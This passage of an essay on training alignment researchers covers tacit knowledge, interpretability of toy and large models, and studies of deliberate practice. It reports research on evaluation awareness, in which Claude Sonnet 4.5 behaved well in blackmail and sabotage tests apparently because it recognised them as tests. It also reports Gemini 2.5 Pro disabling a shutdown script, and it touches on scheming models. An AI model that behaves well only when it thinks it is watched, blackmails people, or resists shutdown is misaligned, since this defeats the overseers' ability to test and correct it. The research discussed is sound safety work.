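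The finding fits Collins's account, in which people learned from someone who was doing the work in front of them. In interviews with 82 of the students, the most common kind of help they described getting from postdocs was hands-on instruction. An alignment programme could act on this cheaply by seating newcomers near people one or two years ahead of them, instead of relying only on a weekly meeting with a famous mentor.

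### What able beginners fail to notice

The closest evidence from alignment itself is a set of interviews. An aspiring alignment researcher asked Neel Nanda, Lauro Langosco (who has studied how AI systems learn unintended goals) and one other researcher what a bright, technical beginner would probably get wrong without realising it. After these interviews and less formal talks with several others, the interviewer came to think that research taste accounts for most of the gap between junior and senior researchers.

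Taste in this sense includes guessing which next step will work. Suppose a proof takes four steps. Someone who picks the right step 80% of the time completes the proof in 41% of attempts (0.8⁴), while someone who picks it 60% of the time completes it in 13% (0.6⁴). A modest advantage at each step compounds into a threefold difference. A beginner who sees only the finished proof can't tell which choices were hard.

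Several people said that beginners read too much into their results. The interviewer at first thought beginners could easily fix this by listing ways the evidence could mislead, and many researchers do seem to learn to do this after one round of peer review. But people sometimes need to be more suspicious of their results than they expect, even after someone has warned them. Beginners also underestimate how hard it is to explain research clearly.

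A mentor can help a trainee develop research taste much faster. One large experiment might take a month, but an experienced researcher can comment on ten ideas in an hour, and the trainee can learn more by predicting the comments first. The comments are less reliable than an experiment, though, and a mentor with bad taste will pass it on just as quickly.

A handful of conversations with successful researchers is weak evidence. Also, if Polanyi is right that experts know more than they can tell, interviews will miss some of what makes them good, and the experts may fill the gap with a plausible theory, like the cyclist who is wrong about how she balances.

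### The mistake that doesn't spoil the result

These studies suggest that people who replicate a paper alone from public code would learn what is written down and what they can work out from their own failures, but would often miss mistakes that don't cause a failure.

Suppose the newcomer's cheerful prompts to GPT-2 Small were on average longer than her sad ones. Her list of numbers, *v*, would then partly represent length. Adding it might still make the model's writing happier, so she would get the expected result and move on. An experienced researcher who saw her prompts would probably ask about length within minutes. Knowing the answer in advance helped her discover that she was using the wrong layer, because that bug hid the effect. It can't help her discover an error that leaves the effect in place, and in original research she will need to catch both kinds of error.

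Nobody seems to have tested this on alignment trainees. It also goes beyond Collins's evidence, which shows how people learned to copy a device but shows little about what they could do afterwards.

Less may go unwritten in machine learning than in laser building. A copied program contains every setting, including the ones its author never thought to mention, so the equivalent of the capacitor's position is already in the file. Two people who download the same weights have the same model, whereas Glasgow and Moscow had different crystals. Researchers can also publish recordings of themselves at work, which could show a stranger the patience that the Glasgow group had to see in person. Collins expects some tacit knowledge to become unnecessary as people package an experiment into a "turnkey" form that anyone can run.

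This is a strong argument about reproducing results but a weaker one about training people. A trainee has to do very little when the code runs the first time. The code usually includes the layer that worked, but not the layers the author tried and abandoned or the reason for looking there. A recording can fill in some of that history, but the expert on the screen can't see what the viewer is doing wrong. Collins calls a related problem *mismatched salience*, where the expert doesn't realise that the beginner needs to hear something and the beginner doesn't know to ask. Somebody has to look at the trainee's work. An AI assistant could do part of this if she uses it to question her experiment and not just to repair the code.

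Public code helps most with the small, open models that trainees practise on. The leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can't learn much of what the engineers there know, even the parts that could be written down. On conceptual problems there may be no code to share, and a mentor has to teach mainly through conversation and criticism of drafts.

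## Interpreting toy models: from modular addition to frontier models

The best-known toy model in mechanistic interpretability only performs modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained its method in enough detail to write it as a formula. Two of them, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, soon tried related methods on a language model about 300,000 times larger. Nanda later led a team that gave up on explaining whole networks this way but still thought its members had learned valuable skills. Their work gives fairly good evidence about which findings and tools carry over from toy models to large ones. It gives weaker evidence about whether people's skills carry over, which is what trainees most need to know.

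### Adding on a dial

The network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs their sum modulo 113, so counting goes back to 0 after 112, as a clock goes back to 1 after 12. For example, given 100 and 50, the correct output is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network is a *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, but it has one layer instead of dozens. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of inputs and tested it on the rest.

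At first the network only memorised, soon getting every training sum right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quickly became almost perfect on the others too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. The network couldn't have got thousands of unseen sums right by memorising, so it must have learned a method.

The method treats numbers as positions on a dial. The network first converts each number into an angle, which for a number *a* and a frequency *k* is

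angle of *a* = 2π*k* × *a* / 113

With *k* = 14, adding 1 to *a* turns the hand by 14/113 of a full circle. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which rise and fall in waves as *a* increases. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

It then combines the two numbers. If *A* and *B* are their angles at one frequency, two identities from school trigonometry give the angle of the sum:

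cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

The network never needs to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it was. Finally, it scores every possible answer *c*, whose angle is *C*:

score for *c* = cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer. At a single frequency, though, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds the scores from all five frequencies.

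| Possible answer to 100 + 50 | Score at frequency 14 | Total over five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

At frequency 14, the answer 45 is almost level with 37. It falls far behind in the total, because the waves agree only at the right answer. (The table weights the frequencies equally, and the real network doesn't quite do this.)

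Lieberum had noticed early on that patterns inside such a network repeat at regular intervals. Nanda then used a *Fourier transform*, which splits a pattern into waves, to find the frequencies in the weights. To check the explanation, he removed parts of the network's output. Its predictions got much worse when he removed any one of the five frequencies, but removing everything else cut the *loss* (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) by 70%. In another test, he removed only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the method needs, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

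The explanation also accounted for the sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. The wave method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, with no visible improvement in the test results. The jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

### What a trainee gets from repeating it

Someone who repeats this study for herself practises several things:

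- training a small network and comparing its results on examples it has and hasn't seen
- using linear algebra to look for structure in weights and activations
- turning a visible pattern into a formula that makes exact predictions
- testing an explanation from both sides, by removing the parts it depends on and then removing everything else
- checking the result on networks with different random starting points, in case the first one was a fluke

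The two-sided test is probably the most useful of these habits. The newcomer who made GPT-2 Small's text happier by adding a list of numbers to its activations had tested only one side. She knew her list was enough to change the text's mood, but not whether the model normally used it.

She would get much less practice if she just ran the notebook that Nanda and colleagues published. Even if she writes her own code, she already knows to look for waves, which was the hardest thing to discover. Nanda had help discovering them too. Besides Lieberum's early observation, he credits mentorship from Chris Olah and others at Anthropic, "without which this investigation would never have happened".

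She would learn more by changing how the network trains. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up work in which different training settings led networks to add in qualitatively different ways. The published formula might then be wrong for her network, and she would have to check that herself.

Modular addition is also unusually well suited to interpretation. It has an exact mathematical structure, every input has the same form, and the five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. No one has explained a language model nearly as completely, and the first serious attempts were much messier.

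### From 144 attention heads to 5,120

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. If a sentence mentions Mary and John going shopping, then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

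GPT-2 Small has 144 *attention heads*, components that copy information from one place in the text to another. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour backwards from the answer and identified 26 heads that are mainly responsible for it. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others stop later heads from attending to John, and those later heads copy the remaining name. Researchers call a group of components like this a *circuit*.

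When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name, backup heads took over. Removing an important part may therefore change very little, which undermines the simplest version of the deletion test. Someone who had practised only on modular addition, where removing a key frequency always made the model perform worse, could easily conclude that the part did nothing. Other heads made the correct answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. The explanation also failed the hardest of the researchers' own tests, so it left out something the model uses.

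The task is still popular. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because its one-word answers make success easy to score, and partly because there are earlier findings to compare with. But the task is now so well known that it's a poor test of whether someone can discover a circuit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 listed heads in the circuit and cited published accounts of them, though it credited the original paper to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research. A trainee who asks an AI assistant for help may get the answer before running any experiments.

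In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 5,120 attention heads and 70 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a network. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, which requires working out the correct answer and then giving the matching letter. Nobody could have practised on this behaviour with a laptop, because even a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing. The full model chose it 68% of the time.

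Three techniques from small models worked well on Chinchilla. The researchers calculated how much each component contributed directly to the answer, looked at which words each head attended to, and used *activation patching*, which means copying a component's activation from one run of the model into another to see how the answer changes. The 45 components that mattered most were 32 heads and 13 groups of neurons. Copying the activations of all 45 from a question with a different correct letter usually made the model give that letter.

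Explaining what those components did was harder, and the resulting explanation was partly right for one format but unreliable for others. The most interesting heads attended to the correct letter and copied it into the answer. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads identified the letter by something general, such as being "the third item in a list", in which case the labels shouldn't matter. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, their simplified account of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. When they used the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads hardly seemed to contribute.

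Intuitions from small models also needed checking. Chinchilla's attention patterns showed that the heads attended to the letters instead of the text of the answers. This ruled out the natural guess that Chinchilla found the letter by matching the text of the correct answer. That guess would have followed from earlier work on *induction heads*, which find a previous appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it.

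According to the list of contributions, Lieberum, who had spotted the repeating patterns in the addition network, led the Chinchilla project and did most of the experiments. The second author, Matthew Rahtz, appears to be the same person who spent eight months reproducing Christiano's paper. He helped write the first version of the code, which was for small models, and a colleague had to redesign it extensively for large ones. The team also thanked two people for help in connecting to DeepMind's models. These details fit the expectation that debugging and experimental habits carry over better than software written for one machine, but they concern only a handful of people, whom DeepMind had already hired.

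### Doubts about findings, confidence in skills

In September 2025 Nanda stopped recommending that newcomers interpret toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including the kind he had helped to make popular. He thought researchers had already shown that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubted that deeper insights would generalise, because the models were so artificial. He was also less keen on finding circuits like the one in GPT-2 Small, because researchers who found one often had no obvious next step. However, he still wanted newcomers to learn activation patching and other techniques, and still suggested practising them on GPT-2 Small.

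His team at Google DeepMind announced a larger change that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would now start from problems that matter for safety and measure progress with proxy tasks, rather than mainly trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It had found progress disappointing, including in a year spent largely on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into more readable parts. The newest models had also begun to behave in ways that were worth studying directly.

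The team no longer considers toy models or GPT-2 Small useful settings by default. It worries about finding "weird quirks that will not generalise", and wants a more convincing reason before someone starts a project there. But it says the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers "transfer well" to important problems outside their usual work. It names five strengths, which the table compares with the practice modular addition provides.

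| Strength the team names | What it involves | Practice from modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Working with internals | Reading or changing activations to monitor or control a model | A lot |
| Deep dives | Finding a reliable explanation for one puzzling behaviour, with whatever tools work | Some, but with a narrow set of tools |
| Scientific mindset | Testing many explanations when there is no clear right answer | Some, though this task has an exact answer |
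| Qualitative insight | Finding the main reasons for a particular piece of behaviour | Very little, as every input is the same kind of sum |
| Unsupervised discovery | Using tools that turn up explanations nobody had thought of | Little for someone who already knows about the waves |

The comparison suggests that toy models are better practice for working with a network's internals than for investigating its behaviour. The team's main example of successful transfer involved both skills.

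### Hiding the test from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model would misbehave when given the chance. Anthropic describes one set of tests from around that time in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The tests used three kinds of exotic scenario, which tempted a model to blackmail someone, attempt murder, or frame a person for financial crimes.

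According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*, and it might have behaved well because it recognised these ones.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers responded with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave that December, explains how they made it. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference:

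*v* = (activations on the test prompt) − (activations on the real-user prompt)

They then subtracted a multiple of *v* while the model worked through the safety tests:

new activations = old activations − strength × *v*

With this change, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases. The newcomer used nearly the same method with her cheerful and sad prompts, so she would recognise the formula and probably the bugs. This part of the job looks like near transfer, even though the two models are very different in size.

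She would have had less practice at the rest. Someone first had to suspect that a perfect score was a bad sign and think of steering as a remedy. The DeepMind team thinks this was a good problem to choose because the obvious alternative, writing more realistic tests, is difficult when a model can recognise text written by an AI. The researchers also had to choose between vectors. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand what each one did. Picking whichever vector produced the most blackmail would have been a serious mistake, since they were trying to measure the blackmail rate.

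Another possibility is that the vector contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests. Subtracting it might then cause bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Much the same problem arises when cheerful prompts also happen to be longer. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. One control would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether the model misbehaves just as often.

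The result is also less clear-cut in other accounts than the jump from 0% to 8% suggests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that steering made the model mention tests much less often but increased misaligned behaviour only in some cases. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* warns that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests probably wouldn't justify confidence in its real-world behaviour.

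Similar steering had a different result on Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to Tim Hua, who had studied evaluation awareness at MATS, it made the model talk about tests less often but had little effect on how often it misbehaved. The vector may have stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it less aware of them. Hua guesses, without much confidence, that Anthropic had changed the training so that the model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Researchers could therefore apply the method to Opus 4.5, but the finding from Sonnet 4.5 didn't simply carry over.

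At MATS, Hua and his colleagues trained models to behave differently in tests and in ordinary use, then steered them from one kind of behaviour to the other. Anthropic included prompts from their paper when it made the steering vectors for Opus 4.5. This is clear evidence that a trainee's work can help with a frontier model, but it doesn't show how much better the trainees became at research. Their models were also much more realistic than a network trained to do modular addition.

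### Would other researchers have done as well?

The DeepMind team makes a plausible claim about transfer but hasn't tested it on people. The team is judging the value of its own experience, and it chose its main example after seeing the work succeed. It says its confidence comes from many projects rather than this one, but readers can't tell how many of those would have gone equally well if other people had done them.

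The team members are also far from typical, since a leading company selected them and they have years of experience and access to its models. Some of their strengths may have led them into interpretability in the first place. A footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes something similar, that safety researchers interested in empirical science seem to have been more drawn to the field. If so, the field could contain many careful experimenters even if working in it made no one more careful. And even if years of interpretability research do build these skills, a month with a toy model might not.

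One of the team's other examples is awkward for it because the researchers never had to look at the model's weights or activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and noticed that it seemed confused about whether to prioritize finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

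The team rightly sees this as good scientific practice. They considered an innocent explanation, found a simple way to test it, and stopped when they had an answer. But a psychologist or software engineer might have done the same. The example supports the idea that careful habits transfer while weakening the case for learning them through interpretability.

The claim about taste is more doubtful still. The team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, have a strong bias towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques, which often leads them to choose badly. It now tells people to try prompting and other simple methods first. If researchers had to unlearn a preference before they could do their most useful work, part of the taste they brought to that work was a hindrance. They may well have better taste now, but they seem to have developed it by comparing methods on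 practical problems and seeing the sophisticated ones do worse.

A fair test would give the same unfamiliar task to interpretability researchers and to equally experienced people from other areas of machine learning, with the same models, time and computing power. The 56 models with hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues released would be a reasonable place to start. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

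### The case for understanding everything

Within days of the DeepMind team's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gave his own opinion and not the company's. He argues, among other things, that two explanations of a model's behaviour can be very hard to tell apart from the outside, for example when a model may be scheming against its developers. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing at each step, and working without that understanding to printing out a few values at a time and guessing.

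His other main argument is that very advanced AI will probably look quite different from today's models, so researchers should want knowledge that still applies when the models change. If they don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. The results for Opus 4.5 give this argument some support, because steering no longer changed how often the model misbehaved, and outsiders could only guess why.

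Gao also thinks the ambitious approach is making progress. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and didn't try to explain the rest of the network. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they train new networks with very few connections, which are much easier to explain than existing models. He expects that they could extend the method to existing models, though he calls this a guess.

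Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can think of. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve and good ways to measure improvement. A sceptic could just as reasonably conclude that full understanding is a very long way off. One commenter argued that it is unattainable, because nobody can be sure of an answer about a model without ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small show why ruling this out is hard even in a small model. The same commenter still wanted some researchers to pursue the ambitious agendas, partly because those agendas seem more likely to apply to future systems. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared later that month, argues that each side has noticed something important and missed something else.

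At least one finding from small models has held in a larger one. Researchers first described induction heads in two-layer transformers, and Wang and colleagues then found them in GPT-2 Small, where they had an unexpected role. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay from August 2025, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving the design of another kind of language model. Nanda's doubts about toy models trained on algorithmic tasks may still be right, because the two-layer models learned from ordinary text, which gave them a better chance of developing mechanisms that larger language models also use.

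If DeepMind's team is right, trainees can use small models to learn techniques before moving on fairly quickly, whereas in Gao's view, studying small models is part of the real work. He imagines researchers first making a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and using what they learn to do the same for GPT-2. A commenter proposed starting even smaller, with one-layer models, and adding layers only once researchers fully understood the simpler ones.

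Trainees would have plenty to work on. In January 2026 a post introduced AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. The modular addition network has about 227,000 parameters, but researchers could explain it because it had learned a clean piece of mathematics. A much smaller network can still be hard to explain. This makes the ambitious goal look harder, but the uninterpreted models are better practice in one respect, because the trainee can't look up the answer.

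## Deliberate practice among musicians, chess players and professionals

A trainee who can't look up the answer also finds it harder to tell whether she got it right, and psychologists who study expertise think people need prompt feedback to improve. The best-known version of this idea comes from K. Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer, who introduced the term "deliberate practice" in 1993.

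### Violinists in Berlin and Cleveland

Ericsson and his colleagues studied three groups of ten violin students in West Berlin. Teachers thought the best group could become international soloists. The second group were good students from the same department, and the third came from a music education department with lower admission standards. Each student estimated their weekly hours of solo practice for every year since taking up the violin. The better groups had practised more, and the researchers concluded that practice could largely account for differences in skill, even among elite performers.

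Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, set out four conditions for deliberate practice:

- A well-qualified teacher works out what this particular student could improve next.
- The student can hold the goal in mind, such as how a passage of music should sound.
- The teacher recommends an exercise that gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
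- The student tries repeatedly, changing each attempt in the light of the last.

The Berlin study measured only part of this, because it asked about practicing alone but not about whether a teacher had designed the practice. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, Ohio, and asked both questions. The interviewers didn't know which group a violinist belonged to, and the violinists didn't know the purpose of the study. The Berlin researchers had explained the purpose before the interview, which might have influenced the violinists' estimates of how much they had practiced.

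| Average hours by age 18 | Berlin, alone | Cleveland, alone | Cleveland, designed by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

In Cleveland, the good violinists had practised more than the best ones, though chance could easily explain the difference. Both groups had practised about twice as much as the third group. Practice hours therefore helped to separate very serious students from the rest, but not the best from the good. Macnamara and Maitra calculate that practice alone explained 26% of the variation in skill, compared with 48% in Berlin.

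Practice designed by a teacher explained 23%, so it predicted skill no better than practice alone. This is mildly encouraging for trainees without a mentor, although the Cleveland violinists had each had about five teachers over some 15 years and had presumably learned from them how to practise. Both samples were small, and students in both cities estimated more hours of current practice than they recorded in their diaries.

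### What "24% of the variance" means

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. According to the corrected figures in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall, but the share differed greatly between fields.

| Field | Variance explained by practice | How often the person who practised more performs better |
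|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 66% |
| Music | 23% | 66% |
| Sports | 20% | 65% |
| Education | 5% | 57% |
| Professions | 1% | 53% |

The last column restates each percentage as a comparison between two people picked at random, assuming that practice and performance both follow bell curves. Chance alone would give 50%.

Variance measures how widely people's performance is spread. The share that practice explains is the square of its correlation with performance, so a correlation of 0.49 gives 0.49² = 24%. This figure describes differences between people and doesn't mean that a chess player owes 24% of her skill to practice. If ten people had each practised for 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the variance in their skill, even though none of them could play well without it. Hambrick and colleagues describe a student who could remember about 7 random digits at first and 79 after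 more than 200 hours of training.

These percentages don't measure how much a newcomer to alignment would improve, which is mainly what she wants to know. Experiments that trained some people and compared them with others would measure that, but Macnamara and colleagues left them out. The correlations they used are hard to interpret. Talented people may practise more because they enjoy succeeding, or less because they need fewer hours to reach the same level. In one study of chess players, those who became masters took from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000 to do so.

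The figure for professions is especially weak because it comes from seven results covering 321 people (programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance sellers). The original analysis also compared activities by how predictable they are, which is probably more useful here, since choosing a research problem is surely less predictable than running. Practice explained 24% of the variance in very predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft.

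### Ericsson's objection

Ericsson replied that most of these studies hadn't measured deliberate practice. In one study of athletes, the total included hours spent watching the sport on television. State-level athletes had watched nearly twice as much as international athletes, who had spent eight times as many hours in individual sessions with a coach. Adding these hours together hides any effect of the coaching. Ericsson (2016), responding to a later meta-analysis of sport, pointed to two estimates that the meta-analysis had excluded, in which individual training led by a coach correlated with performance at 0.87 and 0.92.

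Ericsson and Harwell went back through the 157 results in the 2014 analysis and kept only 14, in which people had practised alone or with individual guidance to improve a skill that researchers could measure reliably. In these, practice explained 29% of the variance. They then allowed for the fact that people remember their practice imperfectly, which makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of practice estimates × reliability of performance scores)

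0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78

Squaring 0.78 gives 61%, which would support Ericsson's original claim. But this result depends heavily on the reliability estimate of 0.6, which is a judgement about how well people remember decades of practice. Hambrick and colleagues note that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability at 0.7 to 0.8. With 0.8, the result falls to 46%.

Ericsson had a good point about television and lectures, but he changed his definition too often for anyone to test his theory properly. In an earlier commentary he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had cited as evidence. Seven of the eight results that he and Harwell later counted as deliberate practice came from studies he had rejected. Even in their selection, practice with a teacher was not clearly better than practice without one (correlations of 0.56 and 0.51, a difference that chance could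 easily explain).

None of the studies of professions met Ericsson and Harwell's criteria for deliberate practice. Hardly anyone has measured it in professional work, so the 1% figure is poor evidence that it fails there. Ericsson's definition also requires teachers who already know which exercises work. Music teachers have had centuries to learn this, but alignment research is new, so the definition may rule out much of it.

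### When to trust an expert's intuition

Expertise researchers have also asked which kinds of experience produce good judgement in the first place. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the best-known account of them. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions:

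- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues.
- The person must have enough opportunity to learn those clues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen many sick infants and had soon found out which ones were infected. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback, but they have little to learn from it because share prices already reflect most public information. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, because people without skill can feel just as sure.

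They also think most professionals have *fractionated expertise*, meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a researcher might be excellent at debugging but poor at choosing problems. Colleagues who have seen her fix difficult bugs may then give too much weight to her opinion about what the field should work on.

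Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues before making each prediction, and he was always right because his hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth calls an environment like this *wicked*. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful.

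Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind only if the setting where people learn something matches the setting where they use it, and wicked if the two don't match. They link this idea to Thorndike's identical elements. By this standard, replicating a known result is kind practice for further replications. It is partly wicked practice for original research because the trainee gets accurate feedback but learns to treat every surprise as a bug.

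### Less than an hour of training

Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was impossible. But people can get better at shorter-term forecasts, according to results from a series of tournaments that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Forecasters gave probabilities for political and economic events, most of which were resolved within months. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of the competition, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events.

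The organisers scored forecasts with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that training in probability and working in teams each made people's forecasts more accurate. The training took less than an hour and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, and to average estimates when they had several. Over four years of tournaments, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

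This gain is small but useful. An improvement of 10%, from 0.40 to 0.36, is like assigning a probability of 58% instead of 55% to the outcome that happened. The result is more relevant to research than the violin studies, because researchers also have to judge uncertain questions and wait for answers. But the participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and they were tested only on the kind of forecasting they had trained for. The tournaments therefore show that a short course can improve judgement on questions that take a long time to resolve, but not that the improvement carries over to other kinds of decisions. The organisers also supplied the questions, whereas much of research taste is finding good ones.

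### Debugging thousands of times, choosing once or twice

Only some research tasks meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. The table gives rough guesses for someone who works 46 weeks a year on small models. "Feedback" here means finding out fairly clearly whether a decision was right.

| Part of research | Are there reliable clues to learn? | Time until feedback | Feedback in a year | Time to get it 100 times |
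|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Yes | Minutes to hours | About 2,300 times (ten a day) | Two weeks |
| Designing an experiment | Mostly | Hours to days | About 140 times (three a week) | Eight or nine months |
| Reading results | Partly | Weeks or months, sometimes never | About 12 times | Eight years |
| Choosing a problem | Doubtful | Months or years | Once or twice | Fifty years or more |

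These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but the first and last rows differ by a factor of about a thousand. Nanda also ranks research skills by how quickly they produce feedback.

**Debugging** meets both conditions. The same code with the same settings usually behaves the same way, and running it again shows whether a fix worked. Feedback is slower and noisier in reinforcement learning, as Rahtz found.

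Designing an experiment comes fairly close to deliberate practice. A researcher soon discovers if her experiment couldn't distinguish between two explanations, or if she forgot a control. But she rarely discovers that a much simpler experiment would have answered the question unless a colleague points it out.

**Reading results** is harder to learn because a wrong interpretation often causes no trouble. The newcomer might learn that her prompts had unequal lengths from a reviewer or a failed replication, but many published results never get a serious replication. She can get more feedback by running follow-up experiments that could prove her wrong or practising on models with planted behaviours.

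**Choosing a problem** probably fails both conditions. New models and methods keep changing which problems are worth working on, so a clue that was reliable in 2022 may be useless now. The feedback is also incomplete and can mislead. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of an employer who hires only people with high test scores and never sees how the others would have done. Likewise, a researcher never sees how the projects she turned down would have gone. She spends months on the project she does choose, and that effort may make it succeed and convince her that she chose well.

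Shorter projects help somewhat, since someone who finishes one every two weeks chooses more than 20 a year. But she mainly learns which problems produce a clear result in two weeks, and the streetlight effect already pushes people towards those. A mentor's opinion comes sooner, but it is useful only if mentors tend to be right. Researchers have measured how much safety experts agree with each other, which is a first step towards checking their judgment, but experts can agree and all be wrong.

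### Physics puzzles as research practice

Some people have tried to create the missing feedback artificially. Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, uses puzzles from Lewis Carroll Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*. In one, the reader has to work out whether a battleship could float in a bathtub. It could, if the tub were slightly larger than the hull and the thin layer of water around the ship came up high enough, because the pressure on the hull depends on the water's depth, not its volume.

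Arnold asks people to work on a puzzle until they are about 95% sure of the answer, then check it and think about how they could have reached it sooner. Most people can follow the questions without much physics, but their first guess is often wrong. The exercise is meant to teach them to notice when they are confused, try several approaches and judge how sure they should be. Someone who did two puzzles a week would find out about 90 times a year whether their reasoning on a confusing question had been right.

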